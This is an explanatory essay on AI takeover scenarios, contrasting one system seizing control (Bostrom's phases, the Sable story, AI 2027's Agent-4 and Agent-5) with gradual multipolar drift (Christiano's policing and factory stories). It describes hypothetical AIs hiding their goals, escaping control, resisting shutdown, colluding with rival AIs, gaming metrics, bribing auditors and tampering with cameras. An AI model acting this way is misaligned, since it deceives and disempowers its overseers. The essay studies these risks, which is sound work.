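# Seizure of control by one AI system and gradual loss of control to many

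## What separates the two kinds of scenario

Loss of control to artificial intelligence is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at enormous cost. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which refers to "one or more" systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also covers one system or many, and it includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be.

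Written accounts of how humans might lose control to AI describe two kinds of scenario. In a *single-agent seizure*, one AI system gains the power to override everyone else and uses it. In *distributed drift*, many AI systems and organisations interact until human decisions no longer control the outcome, and no single one of them is responsible. In a seizure, a laboratory's newest model might, within a week, break into the computers that run armies and power grids. Drift might take thirty years, as companies, courts and ministries each hand a little more of their work to software because their rivals already have.

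### The basic terms

An *AI takeover* is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. A takeover could happen even if nobody died and people were comfortable. For example, it would be a takeover if automated companies and agencies decided energy policy, land use and military spending for ends that no one would endorse, and no election or lawsuit could change their course.

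A *decisive strategic advantage* is a technological or other lead large enough to permit complete world domination. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one session of an online reading group on the book, participants tested the concept on historical cases. One suggested the American atomic monopoly after 1945, arguing that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and built more bombs while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a vast territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have defeated it. A second candidate was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men, which drew the objection that the Spaniards also had smallpox and many local allies.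 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI futures, answered some years later that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look from outside like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice. So even a seizure by one system could involve many parties.

An outcome is *unipolar* if one AI-enabled power dominates and *multipolar* if several coexist. For example, the world is unipolar if a single system can disarm every government, and multipolar if the AI systems of five rival states hold one another in check. The terms refer to the number of powers rather than the number of programs, since one power may run millions of programs.

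The remaining pair of terms describes how an AI system comes to have the wrong goal. Under *outer misalignment*, the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an example in *What failure looks like* (2019). Reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and a system trained on the reports can score very well by suppressing complaints. Under *inner misalignment*, the system learns a goal different from the training objective. Suppose developers reward a model for being helpful, but it learns the goal of gaining influence. It will behave helpfully for as long as that is the best way to gain influence, so its training scores look fine. Human evolution is the usual analogy, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who care about many other things. Either fault can occur in one system or in thousands,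 so the type of misalignment does not distinguish the two kinds of scenario.

### Speed and number

Discussions of takeover often conflate how many agents take control, how fast AI capability grows, and how fast humans lose control. The confusion comes mainly from the term "takeoff". *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capability grows from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days and a slow one decades to centuries, but many later writers call any growth without a sudden jump "slow", even if it takes only a few years.

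Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes several ideas about AI takeoff. A takeoff is fast if it takes little time, discontinuous if it goes much faster than past trends would have predicted, and concentrated if it leaves one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else. Only concentration directly concerns how many actors have the most powerful AI. The report also treats feedback loops, in which AI speeds up AI research, as a separate matter. A takeoff can therefore be fast and still follow the existing trend, with no developer far ahead of the others.

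How fast humans lose control can differ greatly from how fast AI capability grows, as chess shows. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. A given rating gain therefore changes the expected score a lot when the two sides are close and very little when one is far ahead. According to the essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, chess engines improved by a steady 50 points a year for forty years, yet grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later.

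Those figures do not quite fit together. Moving from a 10% score to a 90% score takes about 760 points, or fifteen years at 50 points a year. *Historic trends in chess AI*, by the research group AI Impacts, found mostly regular progress between 1984 and 2018, with a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary improvement. That jump would explain most of the discrepancy. The figures also overstate how well humans were doing at the starting date, since IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Even with these corrections, engines improved at much the same pace for decades, and most of the change in who won came within ten or fifteen of those years.

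Humans who lose control to AI may never get it back. The event to watch for is therefore the *point of no return*, after which humans can no longer regain control, whether or not anyone notices. Christiano describes armies and bureaucracies automating piece by piece until military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. He also describes a war or a cyberattack setting off a cascade of failures among automated systems that society can no longer do without. In both cases, capability grows for years without any jump, but control is lost in days or less. The reverse could also happen. AI capability might leap ahead in a month while people keep handing over contracts, budgets and legal powers for another decade.

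Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, set takeoff speed against number in a two-by-two table in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His own stories fill only the multipolar column. With a typical story in every cell, the table looks like this:

| | One dominant power (unipolar) | Several powers (multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | One system far outstrips people almost at once and takes over | Several systems outstrip people within months and divide control among themselves |
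| Slow takeoff | AI spreads through the economy, then one system pulls away from the rest | Many AI systems and automated firms displace human direction over years |

The best-known scenarios pair fast growth with one agent and slow growth with many. There is a simple argument that these two combinations account for most of the probability. A developer's *lead* is how far it is ahead of the next project, usually in calendar time, and *diffusion* is the spread of its technology to others by sale, publication, copying, leaks or theft. If AI improves fast enough, there may be little time for diffusion before the leader's system is beyond anyone's reach. Christiano's own stories have AI deployed throughout the economy, but he accepts that wide deployment becomes less likely as progress speeds up, and his expectations then move towards one powerful system. In Grace's reading group, he also agreed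 that very fast change could give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

Critch doubts that speed matters so much. His *robust agent-agnostic processes* are group-level processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out their steps, and the central one is competition to produce. On his account, such a process depends on how the agents interact, so it can arise among fast systems as well as slow ones. The rows measure only takeoff speed, not how abruptly a scenario ends, so the ignored military order belongs in the slow row even though the generals might lose their authority in an afternoon.

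### Counting agents

The table's columns have a separate problem, because AI systems are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, begins with a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a swarm of small, cheap ones. Together they end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network, which is a crime. The small models no longer exist by the time investigators call. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the other company's model should be counted with them because it worked on the same plan.

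Whether the copies count as one agent or many depends on what makes two running programs the same agent. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes five things that a model might treat as itself: its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its model family, its goal, its preferences, or the single running instance. In one scenario, a model is told that an identical deployment exists in an independent environment and is asked whether that deployment is also itself. The answer can be yes under any of the first four definitions, but must be no if the self is the single instance. A million copies of one model working for a million different employers are therefore one agent if we count by weights, a million if we count by instance, and perhaps some number in between if we count by goal.

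Agreements between AI systems also make it harder to say whether one agent or many are in control. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to put down any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic whose citizens want different things. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. For example, many agents might follow a code that tells them to favour others who follow it. Once enough of them comply and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining too, and the world may begin to act as one coordinated agent. A thousand AI systems bound by such an agreement would count as one agency under Bostrom's definition.

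A scenario can also begin as one kind and end as the other. One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that AI systems might merge their goals and so avoid the coordination costs that limit human organisations. A country that allowed such mergers would gain an economic advantage, and could end up with its whole economy under one AI, which then turns against everyone. Christiano replied that this would compound the risks he had described without changing their broad outline. But the scenario starts as multipolar and ends as unipolar, so its place in a tally of outcomes depends on which stage is counted.

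Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and many AI models would manage together. It would hold property and act only through a secure digital certificate. Its AI managers would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would have good reason to share authority only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. A-corps that delegated carelessly would lose their assets and fail. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like one agent with coherent goals, and that courts could treat it that way. This is a prediction about entities that do not exist yet, and ordinary companies give some reason to doubt it, since embezzlement and infighting persist in them despite the threat of bankruptcy.

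In Critch's production web, many automated firms, all under the same competitive pressure, trade with one another until they no longer need people. Critch stops short of treating this group-level pressure as an agent, because he thinks that would cause more confusion than it is worth.

For questions about control, a workable way to count AI systems is by whether they might seriously come into conflict. The number matters partly because humans might hope to play AI systems off against each other, or use one to watch another. By this test, a thousand copies that would never act against each other count as one system, while two copies with different employers count separately if they would report each other's misconduct. Nobody can observe this behaviour in advance, so some scenarios will remain hard to classify.

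Carlsmith gives a reason not to put too much weight on the number of AI systems involved. The key risk, in his view, is that more or less all humans permanently lose power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, who have no say in how the world is run even though no single person or institution rules it. He considers the human position tenuous, whatever the takeoff was like, if most of the strongest AI systems seek power in ways their makers never intended and those systems also drive most scientific and economic growth.

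That settles what counts as a catastrophe but not how likely each route to it is. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer because humans are less likely to lose their power in them. Someone could accept this and still agree with Carlsmith. The number of systems also affects what people could do in time to prevent a catastrophe. Stopping or fixing one system at one laboratory might be enough to prevent a seizure of control. In the multipolar case, Critch worries that aligning or shutting down any particular AI system or company would leave the competitive pressure in place, and another would take over its role.

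## Scenarios in which one AI system seizes control

The best-known outline of how one AI system could seize control comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Grace summarises its four phases in *Superintelligence 8*, a later session of her online reading group. The phases differ in how far ahead the developer must be, how much must stay secret, and how badly the world's defences must fail.

### Bostrom's four phases

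Before what Bostrom calls criticality, researchers build a *seed AI*, a system that can work on its own design. They do most of that work themselves at first, and the system gradually becomes more useful. This phase assumes little more than that the developers carry on. The project may be only slightly ahead of its rivals, the AI has nothing to hide yet, and the developers could still switch it off.

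*Recursive self-improvement* begins once the AI contributes more to its own progress than its developers do. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next, which leads to an intelligence explosion. The AI may come out of it with six abilities that Bostrom calls superpowers: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. It does not need all six at the start, since a system that is very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of the world. An AI that can out-hack any team of people still lacks the hacking superpower if the world's security staff, using their own software, can keep it out. This phase therefore requires a large lead over the rest of the world, and the standard rises as everyone else gets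 better AI.

In the third phase, *covert preparation*, the AI makes a long-term plan and behaves well while people could still stop it. If necessary, it also escapes their control. Secrecy matters most in this phase, because the world's defences might well work if anyone thought to use them. The phase could be long. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay published by the Institute of Art and Ideas (IAI), argues that a digital system does not age and could plan over periods that people would hardly consider. But an AI with serious rivals could lose its advantage by waiting. If other developers are six months behind, an AI that waits two years may face several stronger systems.

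The final stage is *overt implementation*, in which the AI acts openly and perhaps kills people at the outset to remove opposition. The plan works only if every defence that could still stop the AI fails or comes too late, so the AI must also be willing to take that risk. A participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of world domination and destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

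The whole sequence depends on intelligence leading to power, a step that the computer scientist Ernest Davis has questioned. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies, in a review that Grace quotes, that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might have the kind of power over us that humans have over mice, or it might be more like an elephant, which has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not rule over mice.

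One reader in Grace's group suspected that humans owe their power mainly to passing on knowledge. Another added that most of our abilities have come from culture in the past 20,000 years, and that changes in intelligence contributed little. This matters less for current AI models, which learn from a large share of what people have written down. Davis's elephant example is harder to answer, because an AI would still need factories, weapons or human helpers to use its knowledge to take control.

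### Two scenarios from 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present their own version of the scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers do not know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that with a superintelligence they would get only one attempt. Steven Adler's review of the book contrasts this with space flight, where engineers can navigate precisely to unfamiliar destinations and can retry a failed landing after spending a few years and some hundreds of millions of dollars.

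In the book's story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which develops goals its developers never intended and hides them. Copies of Sable escape from the company, earn money and recruit people, many of whom do not know they are working for an AI. At this stage Sable is far weaker than the world as a whole. It puts off making itself much smarter because, like Galvanic, it cannot be sure that a smarter AI would share its goals. It also still needs people to keep power stations and chip factories running. It starts a pandemic that makes them dependent on its help, and robots gradually take over their work. Sable becomes superintelligent only late in the story, after which all humans die.

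Unlike Bostrom's AI, Sable makes most of its preparations before the intelligence explosion. A seizure like this could begin without any sudden jump in capability. But it can succeed only if, for a long time, nobody recognises it and no other company builds a stronger AI.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, also begins inside one company. OpenBrain, a fictional American developer, has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any person. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed, which together make a year of algorithmic progress every week. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks far more than for honesty, and it treats OpenBrain's rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations. Researchers find signs of this and warn their managers, but the evidence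 is circumstantial, and the Chinese developer DeepCent is only two months behind. In the race ending, one of two in the scenario, a committee of company and government officials votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising generals, members of Congress and the cabinet, and the narrator calls this probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence through existing institutions. Capability grows enormously within months and the point of no return follows soon afterwards, but most people then enjoy two and a half years of new medicines and rising incomes before the killing begins in mid-2030.

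Up to this point one AI has done almost everything, but now a second, DeepCent's, becomes important. It also has goals its makers did not intend, and in 2028 it recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Each persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and each gains a growing army and robot industry. In 2029 they propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The governments believe it will serve America and China, but it serves the two AIs and has no rival.

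If we count AI systems by whether they might seriously come into conflict, there are two until the deal takes effect and one afterwards. Agent-5 preferred a bargain to a fight even though OpenBrain had a lead of about three months and at least twice DeepCent's computing power. So even a fast takeoff with a clear front-runner did not produce an AI that could safely ignore its nearest competitor. The bargain is the step that needs the most explaining, because a much stronger AI has little reason to share and a much weaker one has little reason to trust it. The scenario addresses this by having both AIs design Consensus-1 together, so that each can check what it will do.

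In a later variant from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), OpenBrain has a smaller lead, with two other American companies just one month behind, and Agent-4 resists shutdown. It joins forces with the Chinese AI and offers its help to governments that fear American dominance. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They cannot wait for better odds, because a third AI, loyal to its American developers, will soon overtake them. They instead settle for a deal that leaves humans with Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

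We should not read too much into the comparison, because Veld also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, and the 10% figure comes from a story. Veld tried endings without Consensus-1, or with a version of it that served many nations, and ran into problems with each. Veld did not know whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination.

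The AI Futures Project has revised other parts of its account. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, conceded in a comment on Veld's scenario that *AI 2027* has a flaw in its other ending, where OpenBrain slows down and Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks Agent-4 would probably find some way to resist. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the team's single most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median was later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

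The group's next big scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow its development until the world is ready.

### Could one project outgrow the rest?

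The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any one project could get far enough ahead to take over, and he argued the point at length with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. He thought most progress comes from many small innovations made in many places, which spread from one project to another. One project could therefore outgrow the rest only if its own discoveries were worth more than everything the others could make and share. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to help its own staff build better tools. The laboratory developed the mouse and much else, but it never got far ahead of the rest of the computer industry, which adopted its ideas.

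Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop left out the most important part, the brains of the people using the tools, which stayed the same as the tools improved. An AI that can rewrite the program that does its thinking would not have this limit. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, so the reaction doubled about every two minutes. If the average had been slightly less than one, the reaction would have died away. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold, and the slow progress before it would give little warning. Yudkowsky also doubted that discoveries would spread easily between AIs, because those with different designs might have little use for each other's insights.

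The reactor example shows that a smooth process can have a threshold, but not that AI research has one or that only one project would cross it. Grace pointed out in her reading group that until an AI contributes more to its own progress than everyone else does, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast, so the front-runner could reach the threshold with several others close behind.

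In the same discussion, Christiano estimated that if a project with a billion dollars became 10,000 times more productive, the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, it would still have only a modest share of world output. With a 1,000-fold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. A project that started with fifty billion dollars would need only a 200-fold gain to reach ten trillion.

Another participant objected that taking over need not involve owning half the economy. It might be enough to control the main armies or to steal faster than others produce. Christiano thought it much more likely that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets than that the firm would rob the world without serious consequences. As an exception, he allowed that if AI research quickly became the most valuable activity in the economy, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end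 up with 90%. He considered this fairly unlikely, especially if people saw it coming.

Turning a breakthrough into power also takes time. Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), gives the example of nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, more than six years before the first atomic bomb test. Rivals can use such a delay to make the same discovery. They need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to get than enough to dominate.

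But rivals need hardware as well as ideas to catch up. In *AI 2027*, China steals an earlier OpenBrain model and still progresses at half the American pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. A country can obtain an algorithm in an afternoon but still need years to build a data centre. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest where progress depends on ideas, and weaker where it depends on equipment that only a few companies can afford.

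### Does size make an AI inefficient?

Another argument against a single winner is that large unified systems lose efficiency as they grow, as human organisations often do. Wu attributes this to members pursuing their own interests, which is harder to notice in a big group, and to extra layers of management slowing down information. An AI made of copies with the same goal would avoid the first problem and, with good communications, much of the second. *AI 2027* relies on this too. Its narrator treats Agent-4 as one agent because the copies have far fewer factions than a human organisation, and an individual copy does not mind being shut down.

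Even with shared goals, an AI spread over a wide area cannot respond as a unit to anything that happens faster than its parts can communicate, as Takahashi (2018) points out in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*. Theorems about distributed computing establish further limits. If a network splits in two, the halves must either stop answering some requests or risk contradicting each other. If messages can take any length of time to arrive, the failure of one machine can prevent the others from reaching agreement. Takahashi accepts that engineers can often work around these problems if the system can tolerate delays.

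The farthest points on Earth are about 20,000 kilometres apart, and a signal in optical fibre covers that distance in about a tenth of a second. Takahashi gives a similar figure for the response time of a human brain, so a planet-wide AI would not be at much of a disadvantage against people. For a copy that thinks 200 times as fast as a person, the round trip would be like a 40-second wait for a reply, which is no great burden on an organisation. The delay could matter in a split-second conflict with a rival AI whose computers were all in one place, but local copies could act without asking, as long as they really shared the same goals. An alliance of separate AIs would have the same delays, and its members would have less reason to trust one another.

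Takahashi's argument about computing power is a stronger objection to the single-winner scenario. Suppose the work of predicting an opponent doubles with each extra factor considered. An AI with a thousand times its opponent's computing power could then consider only ten more factors. Takahashi concludes that a leader would have to be ahead by orders of magnitude to be safe from everyone else. But this depends on the type of problem. If the work grows with the cube of the number of factors, the same advantage would let the AI consider ten times as many.

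So size is unlikely to rule out a single winner, but it may increase the lead a system needs to win. Takahashi also describes how a system might get around this, by gaining a nearly decisive advantage by luck and making it permanent before the others had time to catch up.

### What a single-agent seizure needs

Each of these scenarios depends on several conditions, and the failure of any one could prevent the seizure or turn it into something else.

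| Condition | Does it require speed? |
|---|---|
| The AI has goals that people do not want, and nobody corrects them | No |
| It prefers the risks of a takeover to staying under human control | No |
| It becomes powerful enough to overcome people and any AI that opposes it | No, although a sudden jump is one way to get there |
| Rivals do not catch up before it is ready | Usually: it must outpace them, unless it can hold them back or make a deal |
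| People do not discover its plans, or discover them and fail to act | No, but a shorter preparation leaves less time for discovery |
| Its copies keep the same goals and work together | No |
| It gains factories, weapons or enough human helpers | No, and building them takes time |
| When it acts openly, the remaining defences fail | Yes, if people could still respond: it must act faster than they do |

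Staying ahead of rivals is the condition most closely tied to takeoff speed. Whether the leader can do so depends on how fast it improves compared with how fast the others can copy it or make their own discoveries, so Bostrom compares the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. Slow growth could also end with one winner if the leader kept its discoveries to itself. The speed of the final move depends instead on the balance between attack and defence. Agent-5 had the faster takeoff of the two AIs in the 2025 stories, and once it had dealt with its only rival, it could do everything else slowly.

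## Scenarios in which many AI systems pursue measurable goals

In Christiano's *What failure looks like*, companies, police forces and armies have already relied on AI for some time when things go wrong, and no single system is in charge. He thinks failure will probably differ from the usual picture, in which a powerful AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. The story has two parts, "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". Both assume that people never learn to build AI systems that reliably try to do what their operators want.

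### Part I: going out with a whimper

Christiano expects machine learning to widen an existing gap between goals that are easy to measure over short periods and goals that are not, because machine learning is largely trial and error on an enormous scale. A campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred approaches and keep whichever work. A friend who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants cannot do this, because no result comes soon enough to show whether the help was good. Christiano also contrasts reported life satisfaction with a good life, wealth on paper with real control over resources, and reported crime with actual crime.

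This example expands on his brief sketch of the policing case. A city lets an AI system direct patrols and handle complaints, and rewards it when reported crime falls. At first, the easiest ways to lower that figure also reduce actual crime. The system predicts where burglars will strike, officers go there, and both burglaries and reports drop. Nobody objects to the measure, since so far it tracks what people care about.

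Once the easy gains run out, the system tries other things. In a comment on the essay, Donald Hobson suggested that it might lengthen the form for reporting a crime. Reports would fall, people would soon see why, and the city would bring back the short form. Perhaps the city would also start asking residents whether they feel safe, giving the system a second number to improve. Better policing would improve both numbers, but so would reassuring publicity or quiet pressure on the residents who complain most. If the city bans the pressure, the system looks for other methods. The city can only ban the methods someone notices, so the system is left with those that go unnoticed.

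Patching works for a while, but the systems become more complicated. Eventually officials cannot work out which checks they need, so they give that job to AI as well. The new system also needs a measurable goal, such as the number of irregularities that auditors confirm within a year. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano points out that people who deploy an AI today often have to understand its work quite well, but may automate this step too. By the end, the police systems hide their failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe. A mayor who wants to change course has to rely on briefings, polls and forecasts from other AI systems, many of which would score worse if the reform went through. What the city does no longer depends on what people intend, even though the mayor still holds office.

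People may never all agree that things have gone wrong. The AI systems are improving the same figures that people would normally use to detect a problem, and people do get richer for a while. To a well-informed observer, the changes look much like corporate lobbying or a government agency serving its own interests. Christiano expects legitimate arguments about whether the AI systems' long-term purposes are any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many voters sense that something is wrong and demand reform, but have no clear idea what to reform. A country that slowed down on its own would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

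Some readers asked what AI adds to this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thought Part I described what was already happening. Tobias Baumann objected that organisations have always pursued what they can measure, and that societies have usually managed to limit the harm. He added that a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly means trying things and doing more of what works, and that he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong. He agreed that advanced AI need not favour measurable goals, but thought that overcoming this bias would in some sense require solving alignment.

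Hobson was more optimistic about the patches. He expected a system to cause several public outcries before it found a trick that people missed, and he thought the resulting mistrust would slow deployment. The systems' goals would then end up no further from ours than those of modern capitalism. But he assumed that people would remain the best at abstract reasoning about new situations and would keep the power to switch the systems off. The first assumption was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, and Part I is about how people might lose the power to switch the systems off.

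Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, doubted that a world could remain only partly under human control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as news feeds designed to maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly everything else too. Christiano had already conceded in the same exchange that Part I might be brief in calendar time, with a takeover by robots perhaps about a year later. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures most of a star's energy) in 2050, it is not clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He had concentrated on the Part I period because it was the last in which people could have done something.

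Even the gradual loss of control in Part I may take only a year or two. Christiano has also said that he now regards the catastrophic versions of Part I as cases of AI systems seeking power, and that power-seeking is the main way the problem becomes permanent. This makes Part I more similar to Part II than the original essay suggests.

### Part II: going out with a bang

Christiano gives organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of things that tend to expand their own influence. Training could accidentally produce AI systems that do the same, because it keeps whatever scores well and a system that wants influence has good reason to score well. This would be a case of inner misalignment. One reader found this argument circular, and Christiano answered with the example of a competent system that wants paperclips in the very long run. The system can reason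 that it should do well in training to get paperclips later, so it does well and training selects it.

Christiano does not know how often influence-seeking would arise. Training changes successful systems a little at a time, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending. But if its idea of the goal was still imperfect by then, a little more influence-seeking might raise its score as much as a better idea of the goal would. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking will appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

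Testing might not eliminate influence-seeking behavior in AI systems. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Checks work only while the checker understands something that the influence-seeking system does not. Once only an AI can do the checking, training that AI could produce the same behavior.

At first these systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one misbehaves openly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and resists being shut down. People deal with these cases one at a time. Christiano points out that if people stop every small failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for a proper solution.

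Christiano's "bang" comes once society could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many automated systems stop behaving as intended at about the same time. He expects it during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery is hardest. Some systems break because the crisis puts them in conditions unlike their training, and each breakdown makes conditions stranger for the rest. Influence-seeking systems change their behaviour because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from cooperating with existing institutions. Frightened people make further mistakes. Unlike survivors of an ordinary disaster, who can rebuild, the survivors would share the world with powerful systems they could not remove.

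A simple calculation shows how years of slowly growing dependence on automation could end in a sudden failure. Suppose an influence-seeking system keeps 1 unit of influence if it behaves well. If it defects, it gets 3 units when people fail to recover and nothing when they succeed. Defecting gives it more influence on average once the chance that people fail to recover is above one in three. Suppose also that growing dependence raises this chance from 5% to 25% over ten years. The system behaves perfectly throughout, and its record looks more reassuring every year. Then a war pushes the chance to 50%, and every system with similar stakes has a reason to defect in the same week. Each defection makes recovery less likely, which may lead some of the more cautious systems to defect too, much as in a bank run. These numbers are invented, but any threshold that many systems share would have a similar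 effect.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the systems would defect. He argued that those with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and make society more robust. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment. We might never recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders have a strong way to coordinate and hold one another to the plan.

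Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that something similar had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders took power for themselves without such an arrangement. He suggested that leaders of rich democracies do not launch coups because they would gain little they do not already have. AI systems might have more to gain, especially if they expected people to take back control later. Ngo thought coordination looked difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

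A commenter called niplav described Part II as a collective treacherous turn, in which many AI systems that had only pretended to be loyal would turn on people together. Differences between the systems would also make this difficult. Moving first brings an advantage, so some would be tempted to move too early, and their failure would alert everyone else. Christiano's point about small failures partly answers this objection, since people may deal with the early cases without learning the general lesson.

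A year later, Ngo lowered his credence in Part II of the essay because he found it too vague. It leaves open whether AI systems would need to control armies or only basic infrastructure, and how well they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one by one. The criticism is fair, because Christiano identifies a reason for many systems to fail together but does not show that people would be unable to restart enough of them, or manage without them for long enough, to recover.

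Shulman was more concerned about what readers would take away. An article in Vox had given the impression that Christiano's scenarios involve no conquest by robots. Shulman pointed out that by this stage every effective army would be robotic, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity could not overcome. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of Part II, and that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. He still thought people would lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because humanity could fail more easily in other ways than by losing a clean war. He worried that discussing armies would make unity look like a solution when it would only delay failure.

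Christiano and Shulman also disagreed about Part I. Christiano did not expect AI systems to start killing people early in that scenario, since developers can probably train them to avoid anything that would look bad on video. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had written about AI systems tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that he thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures were ones in which people nearly succeeded and had at least dealt with crude problems such as camera tampering. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise. He expected this defence to fail eventually, but quite late.

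### The factory and its auditors

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a world in which AI runs factories, warehouses and construction sites, picks investments and designs weapons. People can no longer judge a factory design by looking at it, so they judge it by its results. Some of the resulting failures are obvious. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports excellent fourth-quarter results with no revenue behind them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications and make everything look fine.

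These problems are not hard to fix. If people later correct an audit, they train the factory's AI on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They also audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices, with a hundred more in case someone tampers with one. The AI systems learn that an impressive report is worthless if anyone finds it suspicious the next year, and such frauds stop. When criminals' drones begin to threaten cities, new rules and surveillance allow each attack to be traced to someone who is held responsible. These attacks stop too, although hardly anyone understands how the rules work.

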